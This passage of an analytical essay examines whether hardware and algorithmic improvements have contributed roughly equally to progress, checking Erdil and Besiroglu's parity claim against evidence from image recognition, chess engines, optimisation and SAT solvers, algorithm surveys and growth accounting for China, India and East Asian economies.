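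This is good evidence that methods improved a great deal, but it doesn't measure the historical split. Karpathy updated the methods by 33 years but increased the data only sevenfold, while real datasets had grown by a factor of many thousands. He also kept the network small. Erdil and Besiroglu say the improvement needed no additional compute, but the modern version took almost four times as long to train. When Karpathy shrank a vision transformer, a design then common in large models, to the size of the old network, it did worse than the older type of network, so some algorithmic improvements only help at large scale.

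### Weaknesses in the data

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge how little their dataset can support. Several very different sets of coefficients fit it almost equally well, and in 2 to 5 per cent of the refits one of the alternative sets fit best. Most of the models date from the later years, so the researchers could not estimate a separate rate of progress for each year and had to assume a constant one. They warn readers not to treat this assumption as a finding.

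The equation also treats compute and algorithms as substitutes, so doubling efficiency has exactly the same effect as doubling compute, at any scale. They said on LessWrong that this was an assumption, not something they had learned from the data. To test it, they would need models with an unusual mix of the two, such as old methods with huge amounts of compute, and few people train such models.

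If the teams with the most compute in a given year also tended to have the best algorithms, the equation would overstate compute's contribution and understate that of algorithms. If instead the teams that were short of compute found the efficient methods, it would understate compute's contribution. A bigger dataset of the same kind would not correct either error.

The paper also has two slips. It lists gains of 23.7 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, which add up to 37.5, but it lists the gain from AlexNet to ViT-e as 27.6. It also labels the coefficients' intervals as 95 per cent in one place and 90 in another. Neither slip necessarily affects the shares, but there is little reason to trust the shares to the decimal place.

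ImageNet results may overstate algorithmic progress. Researchers could try an idea on the benchmark, see the result and adjust, so some of their improvements raised scores without making models better at recognising images in general. Erdil and Besiroglu call this "overlearning", and point to an experiment in which models trained to resist misleading images did worse on ImageNet but adapted better to other tasks. Overlearning needs no extra compute or data, so their method counts it as algorithmic progress. They also called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision, but used it because better tests were too new to have results for older models.

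### Since 2022

More recent work still relies on these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold gain. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, which it gives as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold, a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also draws on their figure in studying whether AI research could speed itself up. Reusing the numbers does not provide new evidence for them, so the split for image recognition is still a historical result about one benchmark in one decade.

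Some evidence suggests that progress in one part of the field has since been slower. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe that the basic design of vision transformers has hardly changed since 2020, while language models have gone through many refinements. They tested those refinements on images and combined the ones that helped. At almost the same compute, their base model scored 84.2 per cent on ImageNet, against 83.8 for a comparable model from 2022. If Erdil and Besiroglu's equation still held, four more years of progress should have raised the score to about 86.4. The actual gain equals about six months of progress at the old rate, or the effect of doubling compute once.

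That comparison extends the equation beyond the years it was fitted to. Wang and colleagues also changed only the network's design and were not trying to get the highest possible ImageNet score. Their result therefore leaves out gains from better training data or training methods, which may have continued to improve image recognition.

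## Is the split even in computer chess?

Experimental estimates of software's share of the improvement in computer chess range from about a third to three-quarters, depending on the years, the programs and the order in which one counts the changes. For Erdil's period, roughly 1997 to 2015, the closest measurements range from 54 to 67 per cent.

### What a rating gap means

Elo ratings predict results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is:

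1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 points means 76 per cent. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1500 and grandmasters above 2500. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when he lost to Deep Blue, and the best chess programs, called engines, now exceed 3500.

Equal rating gaps imply the same odds but may not represent the same amount of progress, partly because strong engines mostly draw with each other. In *scct nnue cs 4*, a rating list from early 2021, 93 per cent of the games ended in draws. At that rate, an engine that never lost would score 53.5 per cent, a lead of only 24 rating points.

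The measured gain also depends on the choice of opponents. The developers of Stockfish, the leading free engine, played its versions against each other and found a gain of 631 points between versions 3 and 13. The gain is only 379 points on a list that compares many different engines, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) by hippke, a LessWrong contributor.

Extra computing power also adds fewer rating points when an engine already has a lot of it. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke matched Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated this for twelve successive halvings. Examining eight times as many positions per move added 813 points when the engine had little computing power (from 1903 to 2716), but only 62 when it had the most (from 3240 to 3302).

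### The missing rating

Erdil's claim about chess depends on three ratings:

| | 1997 hardware | 2015 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 software | about 2500 | missing |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | about 3000 | about 3400 |

The total gain is 900 points. If the software changes first, it adds 500 points and the hardware then adds 400, a split of 56 to 44. To count the changes in the other order, one needs the missing rating. Software's Shapley share depends heavily on it:

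| 1997 software on 2015 hardware | Gain from software if first | Gain from software if last | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 500 | 700 | 67% |
| 2900 | 500 | 500 | 56% |
| 3100 | 500 | 300 | 44% |

The closest measurement comes from Rebel 6.0, one of the strongest engines of the mid-1990s, rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. In hippke's first attempt to test it on a modern machine, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, a result too one-sided to measure the gap. In a longer match on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest. That implies a gap of 941 points, give or take 63, and a rating of 2689 for Rebel on the new machine. About 200 times as much computing power had added only 274 points. If the typical software of 1997 had gained as much from the faster hardware, it would have reached about 2770, and software's share would be 63 per cent.

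Erdil's figure of 3000 for Stockfish 8 on 1997 hardware is also doubtful. It matches an estimate in hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which used a general measure of processor speed and found that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. A year later, hippke redid the calculation using records of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors, and found that it would have needed a computer from 1997. That puts Stockfish 8 on 1997 hardware at Kasparov's level, about 2850, rather than 3000. With this correction and the figure of 2770 for the missing rating, software's share falls to 54 per cent.

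This is close to parity, but the inputs are rough. hippke warns that, for most years, the match between old computers and search speeds could be wrong by a factor of a few. The experiments also gave Stockfish more memory than many old machines had, and the calculation for Rebel combines ratings from two lists. Using one list for both engines lowers Stockfish 13's rating from 3630 to 3544 and cuts Rebel's gain from hardware to 188 points. It also raises software's share for Erdil's period to 59 per cent, or 67 per cent with his original figure of 3000.

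Starting from Deep Blue would change the result much more. Erdil describes the period as beginning with Deep Blue, but his 2500 rating is for ordinary software. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 chips built specially for chess, so comparing it with a home computer of 2015 would show far less growth in resources and attribute much more of the progress to software.

From the Rebel match, hippke concluded that hardware explained 23 per cent of the progress since 1994 and software 77 per cent. But this calculation counts hardware first, when the engine is old and makes poor use of it. Counting software first requires a rating for Stockfish 13 on the old Pentium, which is missing. Stockfish 8 played at about 2870 when it examined as many positions per move as Rebel had on that machine. If we use that rating for Stockfish 13, software's share averages 57 per cent across the two orders. The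 true figure is probably somewhat higher, since Stockfish 13 is stronger than Stockfish 8.

### Results that favour hardware

Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) instead found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. It examined how chess engines improved with clock speed held fixed. Newer processors also do more work per clock cycle, so fixing clock speed doesn't fully fix hardware. If the comparison included such processors, it would have credited some hardware progress to software. That error would understate hardware's importance, so it can't explain why hardware came out ahead.

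Erdil's and Adamczewski's results probably differ partly because they cover different years. Erdil's period begins when home computers were already fast enough for a good engine to play at Kasparov's level. Adamczewski's result concerns chess progress more broadly, and each doubling of speed added far more rating points on the much slower machines of earlier decades. If hardware and software both improve at a steady rate, but each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last, software's share of the rating gain will rise over time.

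The split also depends on which engines are compared. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes a test by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. Hyatt attributed 360 points to better software and about 800 to better hardware, a split of 31 to 69. But he measured the progress of one program, which could differ greatly from that of the best ones. For example, *Hardware vs Software* (michiguel) cites matches from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) in which Rybka 3, a leading engine of 2008, ran on a single 1.2 GHz core and was about level with rivals that had four cores at 2.4 GHz.

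Hyatt's 800 points and Rebel's 274 are so far apart partly because nobody agrees on what a doubling of speed is worth:

- A forum thread from 2003 derived 35 points from the SSDF's ratings. One participant, Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, suspected that higher estimates came from engines playing copies of themselves.
- *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power between 1957 and 2019, or 73 per doubling.
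- *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) used a formula from Stockfish's own tests that implies 99 points.

These values give about 270, 560 and 760 points for a 200-fold increase in speed. Rebel's measured gain is close to the lowest and Hyatt's figure for Crafty is close to the highest, although the two figures cover different years.

The middle estimate can't be used to divide progress between hardware and software, even though computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in ratings in that study. Engines and computers improved over the same decades, so a comparison across years attributes much of the software's contribution to the hardware. Computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, so at 242 points per tenfold increase it would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that engines gained each year, leaving fewer than 4 for software.

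### Adapting to bigger computers

Some software improvements help on any machine, while others help only on fast ones. In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how much each kind had contributed to progress in computer chess, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to estimate how quickly a large research effort could improve software without faster hardware, and counting gains that depend on faster machines would make that estimate too high. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

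Christiano proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on old hardware, and the tester measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computing power the old engine needs to catch up. In an invented example, the new engine needs only 1 per cent of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times that of the new hardware. The first match would then show a 100-fold improvement in the software on small machines, and the 10,000-fold figure from the second would also include the new engine's adaptation to big machines.

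Several experiments, mostly hippke's, give partial answers:

| Old and new engines | Level of play | Saving in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 | World computer champion of 1995 | about 50-fold |
| Rebel 6.0 and Stockfish 13 | Rebel on a modern machine | about 800-fold |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) and Stockfish of 2020 | Stockfish of 2020 | more than 1,000-fold |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | Stockfish 3 | about 30-fold |
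| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | Stockfish 13 | about 32-fold |

Over the longer periods, the saving seems much larger at a higher level of play, which is what we would expect if engines had adapted to bigger computers. The comparison is loose because the engines and years differ. The Fruit result comes from *The future of computer chess*, a forum thread in which Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as long to think. Participants disputed whether it had enough memory to use the extra time. An engine with little memory for storing earlier calculations may have to repeat much of its work in a long search.

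The Fritz result helps reconcile the conflicting splits. Christiano said that modern hardware would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 championship by far more than 1,000-fold, compared with 50-fold for modern software. Even if the hardware figure were only 1,000, software's log share would be 36 per cent, close to Adamczewski's third. Christiano thought software looked far more important at the 2015 level of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any amount of hardware.

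The two versions of Stockfish show almost no adaptation over eight years, though the figure of 30 comes from just ten games. Over that time, the speed of a good home computer rose about eightfold. Software contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software's share was about 63 per cent.

For the same experiment, hippke gave software only 50 to 70 per cent. Running Stockfish 3 on the faster computer added 189 points, and hippke calculated hardware's share by dividing this by the gap between the versions, either 379 or 631 points. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure software alone. The total gain is therefore the gap plus 189 points, which puts software's share between 67 and 77 per cent. All of these games were played at 30 seconds or less per game, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

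### Neural networks since 2020

Erdil's comparison ends just before the biggest recent change in chess software. Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with handwritten rules. In 2020 Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions and runs on an ordinary processor. *Estimating Idea Production*, which tracks Stockfish's efficiency over time, shows a sudden jump that year. By June 2023 Stockfish 16 had dropped the handwritten rules altogether, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

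Other engines made the same change. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives a rating of 3544 to Rebel 16.2, a neural-network successor to the Rebel of the 1990s, five points below Stockfish 12. Handwritten rules can still compete with many current engines. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a recent forum test, Stockfish 13 using its handwritten rules scored 59.6 per cent against 50 engines, though the strongest clearly outplayed it.

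Neural networks make the split harder to calculate. One person replied to Christiano that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. If so, the new software can't be rated on the old hardware, and the gains can't be averaged over both orders (hardware first and software first) without changing the engine.

Some newer engines run on different kinds of chip. Leela Chess Zero uses a larger network than Stockfish and works best on graphics processors, while Stockfish runs on ordinary processors. *Chess AI* (2021) treats a match as fair when Stockfish examines about a thousand times as many positions as Leela, because that was the ratio on the hardware used in a major engine tournament. That ratio is a convention, and treating different hardware as equivalent would change how much of Leela's strength counted as better software.

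A deeper problem is that chess experiments usually count only the computing power an engine uses during a game, not the computing used to train these networks. A network can play well on a modest computer because its training used a great deal of computing, but the experiments count the whole benefit as software. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that engines had acquired from large computers, or at least measure its effect, and he had planned to use a version of Stockfish from before NNUE. The comparisons with Stockfish 13 neither exclude this knowledge nor measure its effect, so they credit software with some progress that came from using more resources.

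## Is the split even in other computing problems?

In optimisation and logic, where researchers have the best measurements, hardware and algorithms have usually contributed about equally to progress. But a much broader survey of algorithms found that nearly half had hardly improved, so the problems with near-even splits are probably not typical of computing.

### Optimisation

A linear program is a problem such as finding the cheapest mix of animal feeds that meets a set of nutritional requirements. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. Companies use software called solvers for both.

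*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020 on each problem. Better algorithms made the solvers about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, while better hardware made them about 20 times faster on both. On a log scale, hardware therefore accounts for 58 per cent of the total speedup on linear programs and 43 per cent on mixed-integer programs.

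The figure for hardware is less certain than it appears. Koch and colleagues ran both old and new solvers on a modern PC, and estimated the hardware gain separately by running one old solver on that PC and on a Pentium III. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the study as having run new solvers on old hardware, but modern solvers don't run on the computers of 2001. In two small tests the average hardware gain was about 20-fold. It fell to about 10-fold when other work kept the PC's remaining cores busy, and using that lower figure would reduce hardware's share to 51 per cent for linear programs and 37 per cent for mixed-integer ones. The new solvers could also use eight cores at once, which most of the old ones could not, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms also needed more hardware.

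Unsolved problems are a bigger difficulty. The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed, even on the modern PC, on 149 that the new ones typically solved in less than two minutes. If each failure counts as one hour, which was the time limit, algorithms improved 37-fold. If the limit is a day and each failure counts as 100 days, they improved 8,125-fold. Hardware's share would be 45 per cent by the first rule and 25 per cent by the second. Koch and colleagues reject the larger numbers as inflated, but they think their own figures considerably understate the progress in algorithms.

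The split also changes over the life of a problem. Problems almost always go from unsolvable to solved because of a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that most gains come from hardware. The measured share of progress due to algorithms will therefore be higher in a study of recently solved problems than in a study of easy ones.

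Older estimates are closer still to an even split. Koch and colleagues quote Robert Bixby, who co-founded two solver companies and credited machines and algorithms with a thousandfold gain each in solving linear programs. Grace cites another of Bixby's estimates, for a period ending in 2004, after which the algorithms hardly improved for seven years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives figures for mixed-integer programs.

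| Problem | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Hardware's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | Late 1980s to 2001 | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 50% |
| One type of linear program | Up to 2004 | 1,600-fold | 3,300-fold | 48% |
| Linear programs | 2001 to 2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programs | About 1991 to 2015 | 570,000-fold | 780,000-fold | 49% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 2001 to 2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 43% |

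The hardware figure of 570,000 is doubtful. Koch and colleagues measured far smaller gains on ordinary PCs, so the figure probably describes the growth of much larger machines. If hardware had made solvers only 1,000 times faster over that period, its share would be 34 per cent.

The algorithmic figures vary just as widely. Hernandez and Brown report that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a rate that would make them about 28,000 times faster in 16 years. But when Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a leading solver, the average gain was 68-fold. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the 1991 version could solve only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit, which caps the measurable gain on the rest. If hardware became a thousand times faster, its share of the progress would be 62 per cent using Lodi's figure and 40 per cent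 using Hernandez and Brown's rate.

Newer solvers are harder to compare with old ones. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) tested a solver designed for graphics processors on 992 linear programs. At the looser of two accuracy settings, it was 2.6 times faster than a standard method in Gurobi, a leading solver. Part of this gain comes from the algorithm and part from the chip, and nobody can separate the two by running the new method on a computer from 2001.

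### Logic problems

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* has results for every combination of old and new solvers and hardware, so Shapley shares can be calculated without guesswork. The main contest compared three solvers from each generation on 200 logic problems. The paper also reports tests of programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods. The older type searches by trial and error, and the newer type also learns a rule from each dead end.

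| Problems solved | Old solver, old machine | New solver, old machine | Old solver, new machine | New solver, new machine | Software's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By at least one of the three solvers | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 50% |
| Average per solver | 53 | 94 | 80 | 191 | 55% |
| Knuth's older and newer types | 6 | 31 | 4 | 98 | 65% |
| The same, with preprocessing | 4 | 31 | 45 | 104 | 43% |

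The split in the first row is exactly even. New solvers alone add 37 solved problems, new hardware alone adds 37, and using both adds a further 37. However, the new solvers on the new machine solved 198 of the 200 problems, which left almost no room for improvement, so a harder set might have given a different split.

The last two rows show how much the split can depend on one component, preprocessing, which simplifies each problem before the search begins. The older type of solver gained nothing from twenty years of better hardware without preprocessing, but went from solving 4 problems to 45 with it, and software's share fell from 65 per cent to 43. New hardware also helped the old solvers in the main contest by very different amounts. It raised Grasp from 73 problems to 76 and siege from 37 to 93.

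### Grace's six areas

Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, but this was an overall judgement rather than an average of six measured splits. In machine learning, she did not separate the two contributions. The largest number anyone had broken into prime factors grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the computing time used for each record also rose about 10,000-fold after 1990, so she could not tell how much of the progress was due to hardware.

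Her evidence is better for games. In Go, doubling a program's computing power raised its rating by roughly 100 points, though stronger programs gained less. She judged this consistent with hardware providing about half of the progress in Go, as she did for chess.

In physics, simulations of nuclear fusion also showed a roughly even split. But the figures came from a 2004 report in which Keyes and colleagues argued for more work of this kind, and Grace suspected that they had chosen examples that displayed progress. The same report describes simulations of magnetic materials that became 1,000 times faster through hardware and 10 million times faster through algorithms between 1970 and 1995, a split of 30 to 70 on a logarithmic scale.

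### What computing power "explains"

A much higher estimate for hardware comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, in which Neil Thompson and two colleagues examined five fields. They report that computing power explains between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement:

| Field | Measure of performance | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Rating | 49% |
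| Weather forecasting | Error in predicted temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | 73% to 94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of drilled wells that found oil | 85% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure | 87% |
| Chess | Rating | 88% |

As with chess, the analysis has no separate term for algorithms, so these percentages are not shares of progress. The researchers acknowledge that their figures include the algorithm changes needed to use the extra computing power.

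In Go, computing power almost doubled each year, and each tenfold increase was associated with 246 more rating points. At that rate, growth in computing power corresponds to about 71 of the 84 points that programs gained each year, or 85 per cent, although computing power explains only 49 per cent of the variation in ratings. The growth rates for computing power and ratings cover slightly different periods. The protein-folding result is based on only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein structures. It can't be used to separate the effect of AlphaFold's new methods from that of its larger computers.

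Thompson and his colleagues argue that more computing power caused better results, and they cite experiments within each field. US government forecasters, for example, let a model run for twice as long to see whether a faster computer would improve its predictions. Such tests show that computing power helps, but measuring its share of the progress would also require running old forecasting models on new computers.

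### Most algorithms don't improve at the pace of hardware

The best evidence against parity as a general rule is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021). Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks to list 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how much each family had reduced the number of steps required in the worst case.

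Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because a new method made an impossibly slow calculation practical. In neither group did better methods and better hardware contribute anywhere near equally.

The split also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose the old way to find the closest match in a list is to check every item, and a new method halves the list at each step. For 100 items, the new method needs about 7 steps, a 15-fold reduction. For 100 million items, it needs about 27, a reduction of nearly 4 million-fold. The same algorithm therefore accounts for a much larger share of progress on the bigger list.

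| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family | Algorithms' log share for the median family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 14% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 42% |

The last column assumes that hardware doubles in speed every two years. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when problems reach a size of about a trillion. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. For models trained with very little compute, algorithms may have improved less than hardware over a decade.

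However, counting steps in the worst case can miss practical progress. Sherry and Thompson count no improvement when a method's running time still grows exponentially with the size of the problem, because large problems remain out of reach. By that rule, SAT solvers would show no progress over the past twenty years, although they now solve many more real problems. Better software made linear programming nine times faster while, according to Koch and colleagues, the theory advanced little. Some of the families that seem to have stood still may therefore have improved in practice.

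The survey also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, which *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) examines. That paper also cites evidence that over half of the problems in one dataset have a parallel algorithm, which divides the work among many processors. These algorithms typically run 10 to 100 times faster on a personal computer and can run a million times faster on a supercomputer. But they do so by letting people use more resources, not by reducing the total computation needed.

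### Are the studied problems a fair sample?

The split is probably not even in other computing problems. Grace warned that problems with good measures of success may improve faster than others. Hernandez and Brown point out that progress in linear programming is easy to track because the problem was commercially valuable and companies released distinct versions of their solvers. Both facts are also good reasons to expect the algorithms to have improved.

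The test problems also have to suit both generations of hardware and software, as in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*. A comparison designed this way is unlikely to show that either hardware or software produced nearly all the progress.

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms have hardly improved for roughly 50% of computing problems, have improved far more than hardware for 14%, and have made a moderate contribution for the other 36%. If researchers study only the last group, they will conclude that hardware and algorithms usually make comparable contributions, even though this is true of only about a third of the problems.

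The choice of examples doesn't always favour parity. People who want to show the value of software will pick fields where it made the most difference. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson note that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. Someone who wants to show the value of hardware would just as naturally pick weather forecasting or oil exploration, where organisations spend heavily on supercomputers.

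The studies also overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than papers. Linear and mixed-integer programming appear in Grace's survey, Hernandez and Brown's paper, and the work of Koch and colleagues. SAT solving and chess each appear in at least two of the studies that Erdil and Besiroglu cite as evidence that hardware and software have been about equally important.

Grace found direct evidence that the choice of problems affects measured progress in SAT solving. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, where organisers chose the problems without knowing how the solvers would perform, solvers improved by only about 5 to 15 per cent a year. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, software that cut solving time by 10 per cent a year would account for less than a quarter of the total progress. Gains were much faster on collections of problems that researchers chose afterwards. In one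 collection, a 1994 solver needed 311 seconds for a problem that a 1996 solver finished in 0.02 seconds.

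## Is the split even in economic growth?

By the best-known estimates, about half of the growth in output per worker in China and India between 1978 and 2004 came from more resources and half from better efficiency, though the figures for China rest on disputed statistics. Economists have found uneven splits elsewhere, with growth coming mostly from more resources in South Korea and Singapore and mostly from better efficiency in the United States.

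### How growth accounting works

Robert Solow set out the standard method in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). In a common version of it, output per worker depends on capital per worker (machines, buildings and so on) and on TFP:

y = A × k^α

Here y is output per worker, k is capital per worker and A is TFP. The exponent α, called the capital share, is the percentage by which output per worker rises when capital per worker rises by one per cent. Economists usually estimate α from the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, because the two should be equal in a competitive market. If α is 0.3, doubling each worker's capital raises output per worker by only 23 per cent, whereas doubling the petrol doubled the distance the car could travel.

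In growth rates, the equation becomes:

g(y) = g(A) + α × g(k)

Suppose output per worker grows by 5 per cent a year, capital per worker grows by 6 per cent, and α is 0.3. Capital contributes 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 percentage points. The other 3.2 points are TFP growth, so the split is 36 per cent resources and 64 per cent efficiency.

TFP is whatever the inputs leave unexplained, so it reflects new technology but also changes in government policy, political unrest and even the weather. It also includes measurement errors. If statisticians overstate output growth by one percentage point but measure the inputs correctly, they overstate TFP growth by the same amount.

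### China and India

Erdil took his example from Bosworth and Collins (2008), in *Accounting for Growth*. They assumed that α was 0.4 in both countries and that each extra year of schooling made a worker 7 per cent more productive. These are their estimates, in percentage points of growth a year, with TFP's share worked out from them:

| Country and period | Growth in output per worker | From capital | From education | From TFP | TFP's share |
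|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1978–1993 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 56% |
| China, 1993–2004 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 46% |
| China, whole period | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 51% |
| India, 1978–1993 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 48% |
| India, 1993–2004 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 51% |
| India, whole period | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 48% |

The shares are close to half in both countries and in both periods, even though output per worker grew about twice as fast in China. Education counts as a resource in these figures. Treating a better-educated workforce as a more efficient one would raise the efficiency share to 55 per cent in China and 61 per cent in India.

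The even split does not hold within individual sectors of the two economies. TFP accounted for about 63 per cent of growth per worker in Chinese industry but 38 per cent in Chinese services. In India, its share was higher in services (71 per cent) than in industry (25 per cent), although Bosworth and Collins suspect that the figures for Indian services are somewhat too high.

Some of the growth came from workers moving from farms to industry and services. In 1978 a worker in those sectors produced roughly three times as much as a farm worker in both China and India. Such moves can raise national output without any increase in the total number of workers or machines, and the gain is counted as TFP in the accounts for the whole economy. Bosworth and Collins attribute about a quarter of the growth in Indian output per worker to these moves. In China the share was about a quarter before 1993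 and 15 per cent afterwards. This is a real gain in efficiency, but it ends when few people are left to move.

The result also depends on the assumed capital share. Several other studies of China used 0.5 or more. Bosworth and Collins doubt those values, because capital and output rise together in any fast-growing economy, and a statistical analysis can mistake this for a strong effect of capital. Their own estimates can be recalculated for other values of α:

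| Capital share (α) | TFP's share, China | TFP's share, India |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 33% |

All of these splits are comparable in Erdil's loose sense, but only 0.4 makes them nearly equal.

### How fast did China grow?

Chinese statisticians asked firms to report their output at the previous year's prices. This is hard to calculate, and many firms may have reported the same growth figure before and after adjusting for inflation, which would make rising prices look like rising production. Bosworth and Collins therefore used a different price index for industry, which lowered their estimate of China's growth.

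*China's Growth and Productivity Performance Debate Revisited* (Wu, 2014) went much further. It noted, for example, that by 2008 the official output of the larger industrial firms was 10 per cent higher than the official output of all industry, large and small. After adjusting the figures for output, employment and capital, Wu estimated that TFP had grown by 1.1 per cent a year since the reforms of 1978, compared with 3.2 per cent in the unadjusted data.

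If capital and education contributed 3.5 points a year, as Bosworth and Collins estimate, the split would be 52 per cent resources and 48 per cent efficiency using the unadjusted figure. It would be 76 to 24 using Wu's adjusted figure, almost the same as the pessimistic 75/25 that Erdil mentioned. This calculation is rough because Wu also revised the inputs and his data run to 2012. Most of the other reform-era estimates he reviews put efficiency growth between 1.4 and 3.8 per cent a year, which would make efficiency's share between 29 and 52 per cent on the same assumption.

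The result also depends on the years chosen. Wu found that TFP grew by 4.1 per cent a year from 2001 to 2007, then shrank by 0.8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2012. Economists have still not settled what happened after 2007, and *China's Economic Slowdown* (Brandt, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim that TFP growth has fallen since then as still to be tested.

Erdil knew these numbers were fragile. Shortly before he proposed the parity hypothesis, he wrote *Is Chinese total factor productivity lower today than it was in 1956?* (2023) about the Penn World Table, a widely used dataset in which it was lower. He thought the dataset attributed far too much growth to education and credited capital with some of farmland's contribution. With rough corrections for both, Chinese TFP rose 2.36-fold after 1970 instead of staying flat.

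He also noticed that China's economy grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004 in the Penn World Table, but by 9.2 per cent in World Bank figures. If 6 per cent is right and inputs grew as Bosworth and Collins estimate, TFP accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in output per worker. Published data are therefore consistent with almost any efficiency share for China from a tenth to a half.

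### Growth through accumulation in East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had grown almost as fast in earlier decades, and many economists had assumed that their efficiency had improved extraordinarily quickly. Young (1995), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, argued that most of their growth came from more workers, more education and more capital. In Singapore, the most extreme case, the share of the population in work rose from 27 per cent in 1966 to 51 per cent in 1990, and investment rose from 11 per cent of output in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984.

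Paul Krugman brought this argument to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994). He stressed that such growth could not last, because a country that has already put half its people to work cannot double that share again. He thought China's growth, too, had come mainly from inputs when measured from the early 1960s instead of 1978.

Young's figures are weaker evidence against the parity hypothesis than this summary suggests. The estimates below come from Young (1994), an earlier version of his paper that differs slightly from the published one. They cover 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong) and exclude farming in South Korea and Taiwan.

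| Economy | Yearly growth in output | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly TFP growth | TFP's share of growth in output | TFP's share of growth per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 32% | 49% |
| Taiwan | 9.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 25% | 48% |
| South Korea | 10.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 32% |
| Singapore | 8.5% | 4.0% | −0.3% | None | None |

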